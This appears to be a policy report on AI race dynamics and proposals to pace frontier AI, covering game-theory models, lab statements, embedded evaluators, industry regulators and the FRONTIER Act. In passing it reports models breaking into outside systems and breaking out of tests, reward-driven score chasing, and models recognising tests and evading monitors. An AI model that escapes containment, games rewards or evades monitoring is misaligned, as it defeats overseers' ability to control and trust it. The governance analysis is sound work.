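*Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance may set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In the model, whether the firms race depends on the risk, on trust and on how quickly they can see what their rivals are doing. When the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival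 stops as well.

If each firm knows that its rival is rational and can see immediately when the rival stops, both stop at a definite point. The two economists then assume that each firm suspects its rival might be a firm that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. At intermediate trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and a further improvement restores it.

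Their second model, in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is closer to pacing, since firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is:

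- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms race, and both prefer a joint race to joint pacing.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and both firms do better by pacing.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Between the cutoffs, the situation works like the assurance game. Below the lower one, the firms don't want caution at all, so the case for a law would have to rest on harm to everyone else, which the model leaves out.

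Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the middle range. Suppose firms see a rival's progress only when it releases a model, six months after building it. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In part of the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that embedded evaluators could shorten it.

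In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled three labs from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs compete for a commercial prize. Each keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Gan assumed that a full-speed race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, based on figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

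| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| One common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab alone adopts the research level of the strictest rule, its rivals cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves only 27% of what the same restraint achieves when it binds everyone. A pledge by all three labs wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Gan also tested a version of what the White House Accord's audits might do. If every lab raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%.

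These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the race is built into the model and isn't evidence that real labs are in one. Under the strictest rule, labs would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the strictest rule still cuts it to about 4%.

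Gan found one other way to slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the labs as equals, but in reality some labs are ahead of others, and leaders and followers have different reasons to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* distinguishes between the two. In its pacing equilibrium, the follower runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits for it if safety research is not too far behind. A leader that agrees to pacing may therefore have to give up its lead, and an equal split of the payoffs hides this. The main finding of the 2026 experiment is that falling behind drives players to develop unsafely.

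In both worked games, the labs also play only once. Suppose instead that they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each will race for ever after the other's first betrayal. A lab that betrays a careful rival gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to stay careful if it expects more than one further round. Repeated play can therefore produce restraint without a regulator, but only if each lab notices a betrayal in time and future rounds matter enough to it. Askell and her co-authors warned that very fast progress would make AI development more like a game that labs play once. If recursive self-improvement gives one lab a decisive lead, its rivals may never get the chance to retaliate.

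Monitoring also costs money, which the simple games leave out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries, finds that the gains from mutual restraint can cover the cost of verification. But voluntary cooperation fails once the monitoring it requires costs one side more than that side gains, and closely matched rivals need more monitoring. Frontier labs are closely matched, though they may find it easier than countries do to let inspectors in.

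The most serious omission may be disagreement about the risk. Suppose two labs both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts its probability at 20% and the other at 5%. By the arithmetic of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the worried lab is in an assurance game and would hold back if its rival did, but the confident lab would race regardless. Verification would only show the worried lab that its rival was racing, so it would race too. The worried lab needs a penalty that changes the confident lab's choice, so it has good reason to ask for a law even though it would need no law to restrain itself.

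Public descriptions of the race rarely settle whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained that AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but that any lab that slowed alone risked defeat. That is true of both games. They differ in what a lab would do if it knew that all its rivals were holding back. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Those answers fit an assurance game, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, because it gains most when its rivals believe it and hold back. Which game each lab is in therefore remains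 an open question that the labs' statements cannot settle.

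## What the labs have asked governments to do

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked governments for transparency laws, which would make labs disclose how they test their models. By the end of November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted regulators to have the power to stop a training run. OpenAI was also calling for limits but did not say who would enforce them. Almost none of these proposals would bind the company proposing it if rivals refused to go along and governments did nothing.

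### June: outside tests and the power to stop a release

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development worldwide, alongside its research on how much of its own code Claude was writing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarised the argument that AI might keep speeding up its own development and that the world lacked the tools to slow that process deliberately. Such an option does not bind anyone, including Anthropic, until someone builds the means to use it.

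Anthropic made a more specific request the same month, when it published a framework for legislation. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why the company had previously asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own safety policy. In his experience, a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95% of the compliance effort into items that turned out to matter little. Disclosure would meanwhile produce the evidence for a better law.

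Amodei thought the evidence had now arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expected that biological risks might soon follow, and that AI systems acting on their own might become a serious danger not long after.

He proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test the largest AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

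The accompanying framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It applies only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Congress could override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

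Anthropic's summary of the framework is milder on testing than Amodei's essay. The essay calls for mandatory testing by an outsider. Under the framework, developers test their own models, and at least one independent evaluator publishes a review of the results. Anthropic also wrote that policymakers could begin with lighter rules and adapt them as models improve. A legislator who followed that advice could pass a law much weaker than one creating a Federal Aviation Administration for AI.

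Amodei wanted the law to confine the blocking power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism. He had practical reasons to worry about arbitrary decisions, because the Trump administration was already holding models back that summer with few published rules, as Nolan described. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such a statute would have constrained the government as well as the labs, so even a lab that cares little about safety has a reason to want one.

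### July: a request for tools

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The software developer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

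The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of AI development as AI automates it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement was much less demanding than Anthropic's June framework because it did not ask for compulsory testing or a power to block releases. It also left the signatories' employers free to carry on as before, even once the tools existed.

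The signatories accepted that competitive pressure prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone. Experts who spoke to Nolan said labs therefore wanted government to act as a neutral party that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. He had also discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. In the Financial Times, he proposed an international body for AI.

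Many people could sign because the text was short and vague, but they differed on what should happen next. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the labs would coordinate voluntarily before the government stepped in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause. By November, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely, according to VandeHei and Allen.

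The companies also disagreed about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison noted that Anthropic was conspicuously missing from the signatories of another statement, on open-weight models, released days before "Pacing the Frontier". In Anthropic's response, Amodei warned that criminals could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but denied that the company had ever sought a ban. A system for pacing AI would have to settle this disagreement, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

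### September: from an option to a plan

Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that an option to slow down was no longer enough and that labs should slow the rate at which they improved their models. One reason was that AI research had sped up drastically since about the start of summer, mainly because AI was doing more of it. METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic to investigate this question, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Amodei's other reason was that models had broken into outside systems in a series of tests, and he feared that more capable models could do the same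 on a vastly larger scale within 6 to 12 months.

He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used them well. His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier labs admit embedded evaluators, whose job includes reporting incidents and helping to assess how the labs train their models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Governments help, partly because some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult.
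3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, admitting inspectors, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier labs. It made no such commitment on the second or third. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid falling behind, because admitting inspectors puts a lab at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. Inspectors could also give labs in an assurance game reliable knowledge of how carefully the others are working, which they now lack, but only if the rivals admit inspectors too.

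According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and Altman said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. The governments needed for the third step were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. But the White House took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his next essay.

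### November: OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI's fullest proposal began with the company's record on perplexity, which Pachocki published on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it was not trained on, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, for successive models tested on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

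If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, and the model that did the mathematics gave it about 47%. Pachocki argued that small gains in prediction bring abilities that nobody foresees. He expected more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches about 50%, and wrote that he didn't know what they would be. A lab that tests only for known dangers could miss them, but a limit on perplexity would apply before anyone had thought of the right test.

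He therefore proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. He thought AI could produce many advances in training methods as early as 2027, too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. But Mint]'s *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. Altman backed the proposal and suggested that labs discuss it under the White House Accord.

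On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that labs demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They wanted limits even for a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

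This memo is only partly a request to governments. It calls for shared standards and describes the extent of superintelligence as a question for society. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out that the memo does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI did not promise to stop at a particular threshold if others went past it, but Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. That promise binds OpenAI whatever its rivals do, but without a test for when control is at risk, outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken it.

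### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei had published his second essay a few hours before the memo. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he now asked for a statute, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out its five principles:

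1. **Risk assessment.** A lab would assess each new frontier model when it began to train it and when it began to use it internally, as well as at release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
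3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to give them access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. It could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gave no figures. He preferred this to a cap on computing power.

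The biggest change since June is that regulators could act before a model's release. A lab can use a dangerous model internally without ever selling it, and a power to block releases would not prevent that. For example, one of the models that broke out of a test that summer was an OpenAI research prototype that the company says it never intended to release.

The 60- to 90-day wait would set research back by less than its full length, because a lab could keep using its previous model. If the new model made research 1.5 times as fast, 90 days of work with the old model would take 60 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait would set the lab back by 30 days. If the new model doubled the speed, the setback would be 45 days. The rule therefore delays a lab most when a model is a large improvement on the last one, which is also when researchers most need time to study it.

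Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thought the waiting periods were too short and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also reported a deeper objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argued that regulators can't judge models case by case because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. If they are right, the second and fifth principles depend on a science that doesn't yet exist. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would avoid the problem by permanently banning superintelligent AI.

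The first principle also has a weakness. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported compulsory risk reports but doubted that a law could specify a report that would be hard for a reluctant lab to game. Embedded evaluators might help by comparing a report with what they saw inside the company.

Amodei wanted the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A lab that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

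OpenAI and Amodei stressed different kinds of distrust. Altman and Brockman complained that they couldn't tell whether other labs worked to comparable standards, a problem that reliable inspection might solve. Amodei worried about a company that would refuse to be careful whatever inspectors found, and only a penalty or a power to intervene can restrain such a company. Anthropic began following parts of its own plan without waiting for a law, including a trial of a 14-day version of the speed limit, but Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

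Two other industry leaders supported government action around the same time, in much less detail. Hassabis, who had separately proposed a standards body for the industry, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact under which humans would always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". Neither leader specified a test, threshold or delay, so their statements did not commit their companies to anything.

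### December: what should a limit measure?

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code and solve problems, can make it far more capable while barely changing its loss.

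Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported the figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for general ability:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
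| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged that gains from step-by-step reasoning don't show up in perplexity, and he wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan's figures are therefore strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker evidence against what OpenAI proposed.

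Kaplan also objected that labs could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it, and that they might respond by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers intended. Among Anthropic's recent models, larger ones scored better on an automated test for misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. A cap on pretraining could therefore make models less safe, though Kaplan cautioned that larger models are also better at recognising a test.

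He preferred to combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the results for models that outsiders can't use. Either company's plan would be hard to verify. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from code that only OpenAI can see, and the two labs measure loss on different data, so nobody can compare their losses directly.

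Anthropic also disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Most of those models would therefore fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic's June threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more of them, but it too will miss more capable models as training methods improve. This supports Amodei's later preference for thresholds based on capability, provided that regulators can measure capability.

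### Where the proposals conflict

| Proposal | What it asks for | Binding on the asker if rivals refuse? | Main point of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's option to slow down, June | Means of pacing AI worldwide | No | Sets no rule for when to use them |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Transparency, testing, power to block releases | No | Doesn't let regulators stop training, as Amodei later proposed |
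| "Pacing the Frontier", July | International tools for pacing | No | Signatories differ on whether labs or governments should act first |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Embedded evaluators, then agreed limits on pace | Only the evaluators | Trump rejected a slowdown |
| OpenAI's common limits, November | Capability thresholds, with proof of safeguards | No specific threshold | Leaves enforcement open, while Amodei wants a law |
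| Amodei's five principles, November | Testing, power to block training, a 60- to 90-day wait, capability thresholds | Partly, as experiments | Sanders and Casar want a ban instead |
| Hassabis's endorsement, November | A global pact on human control | No | Names no limit or method of enforcement |
| Kaplan's reply, December | Several capability and safety measures, checked by auditors | No | Rejects loss as the main yardstick |

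## An industry body under government supervision

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body that would set standards and test models under federal oversight, as a middle course between self-regulation and a government regulator.

Supporters of a supervised industry body want to combine the labs' expertise and speed with the state's power to make every lab join and to punish those that cheat. That power matters most if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where inspections alone would not stop them from racing.

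### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

Most versions of the idea borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes in detail. Every American brokerage firm and its individual brokers must belong to FINRA to trade securities. No other body can register them, so a firm that FINRA expels has to stop trading. Fees from more than 3,000 member firms give FINRA a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises it.

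FINRA writes the rules, and the SEC can reject them. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC also sets requirements for who sits on FINRA's board, and most directors must currently come from outside the industry.

FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

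The system has failed at times. In 1994 a scandal broke over Nasdaq share dealers who were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which had not stopped them. The SEC responded by requiring it to have more public representatives on its governing board. Bernie Madoff later hid an enormous fraud among thousands of other brokers, and FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas noted that the SEC has compared the model with alternatives and consistently judged that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost are worth the risk of capture.

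### Giving the Frontier Model Forum legal powers

Thomas, a Harvard law student, argued that the AI industry already has the beginnings of a body like FINRA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to support safety research and share good practice. Amazon and Meta joined later, and by April 2026 every major frontier lab except xAI was a member. The Forum coordinates its members' work on managing risk, but it has no power to make companies join or to punish those that ignore its advice.

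In Thomas's view, any regulator of frontier AI has to solve four problems:

- **Competition.** A lab that spends more on safety falls behind those that don't.
- **Private knowledge.** Much of what a regulator needs to know is secret or exists only in the heads of the labs' staff, and government salaries rarely attract such people.
- **Speed.** A rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next.
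- **Irreversible harm.** Courts act after an accident, and a company that has caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay for it.

Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join the Forum. The Forum would write and enforce the rules, and the agency would have the final say. The agency also needs that power because the American constitution limits how far Congress can hand lawmaking to a private body. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The labs would fund the Forum through fees, so it could offer market wages, and they would lend it staff to help write audit rules. The statute would also let rivals agree on common rules without breaking antitrust law.

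In Thomas's example, a lab's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The lab must then run further tests on the model and send the Forum the results before releasing it. If the lab releases the model without doing so, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the lab. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

Thomas concluded that no lab would then lose out by investing in safety, but that is true only of competition between members. A Chinese developer would be outside the system unless it wanted to sell in the United States.

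### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* starts with less compulsion. The new Standards Body would write tests for frontier models and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the labs about the tests, but eventually it would write them independently and keep them secret so that labs couldn't train their models to pass.

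Labs would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

The body would use scores on a set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. A highly capable model would therefore count even if its developer had trained it with relatively little computing power, unlike under California's law. But the review Hassabis proposes would take place before release, so it would miss a dangerous model that a lab used only internally.

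Industry would provide most of the money, which Hassabis thought necessary to attract good staff and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He did not say who would appoint them, how many seats the labs would have, or whether the independent members would be a majority. FINRA's history suggests these details matter a great deal.

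Leaders of rival companies liked the plan. Fortune (2026) reported that Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed it, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported praise from Sam Altman and from Elon Musk, whose own company had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. Axios also noted that Amodei's plan, unlike this one, would let a federal agency block a release from the first day.

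Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, and in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) he described his talks with the administration as "very positive". According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been involved in developing. In September, however, the White House chose the Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, and in early December the standards body was still a proposal.

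### A market of licensed assessors

A government could also have private regulators compete with each other. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 OpenAI paper on cooperation between developers, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that it thinks can achieve it. Every company covered by the law must buy the services of one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the result.

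Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would produce methods of oversight that a government would not invent. But a company may choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator is lenient. Thomas objected that officials would have to run their own tests to check whether the assessors' results were valid, and so would repeat the assessors' work.

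The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict assessor's clients have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax assessor's clients have a 2% chance. The chance of a clean record after five years is about 98% for the strict assessor and about 90% for the lax one. The government would usually have no disaster to use as evidence when deciding which licence to withdraw, so it would have to judge the assessors by near misses and by the quality of their methods.

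### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The best-developed version of this idea is Obernolte and Trahan's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
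| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed "independent verification organization" |

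The yearly auditor checks whether a lab has followed its own framework. The verification organisation judges whether the framework and the lab's safeguards are good enough, including for models the lab uses only internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

The bill's standard for "good enough" requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this would allow some very dangerous models. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion could pass despite a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $100 billion. The people harmed might also get few of the benefits.

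At least every six months, the verification organisation would send its report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the lab couldn't withhold unfavourable findings. The lab would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the organisation would have seven days to say whether the fixes were adequate. A lab that withheld records or failed to respond could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for leaving a fault uncorrected, though the Under Secretary might be able to use regulations to add a duty to correct faults. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the licensed-assessor model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix such faults early.

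The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one deliberately could face ten years in prison. A lab could get a hearing at the Commerce Department within weeks, but it couldn't go to court until the order became final, except on constitutional grounds.

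The power may be wider than its name suggests, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present even when no disaster is about to happen. Fathom assumed the narrower meaning, and a court might have to settle the question. The bill would also limit the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on this ground. That would rule out some of the improvised interventions that delayed models in the summer of 2026.

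A weakness of the bill is its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold. Only Congress could extend the main duties to such models.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to two House committees. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could get a floor vote in December. Trahan outlined her reworked version on 19 November, but the full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues wrote that, besides sparing stricter state laws, her version would require disclosures and audits when labs use AI to build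 new models with little human involvement. Unless the House and Senate pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Chemical plants: membership without penalties

The chemical industry shows what can happen when an industry body has rules but no real penalties. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association did not expel companies that fell short.

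Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the federal government, covering about 3,600 chemical plants owned by some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type to judge whether each firm was cleaner or dirtier than similar firms. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

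Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. Firms that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to belong, which suggests that some joined for the programme's reputation. However, if non-members copied the codes, the programme could have helped the whole industry without creating a difference between the two groups.

Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. But a separate study of theirs found that the programme had cut accidents by more than half. One possible explanation is that people notice an explosion and it damages the whole industry's reputation, while the public can't easily trace a gradual release of chemicals to one firm. If so, a voluntary AI body might do more to prevent public incidents like the Hugging Face attack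 than to stop labs quietly shortening their tests.

### Nuclear power: inspection with a regulator behind it

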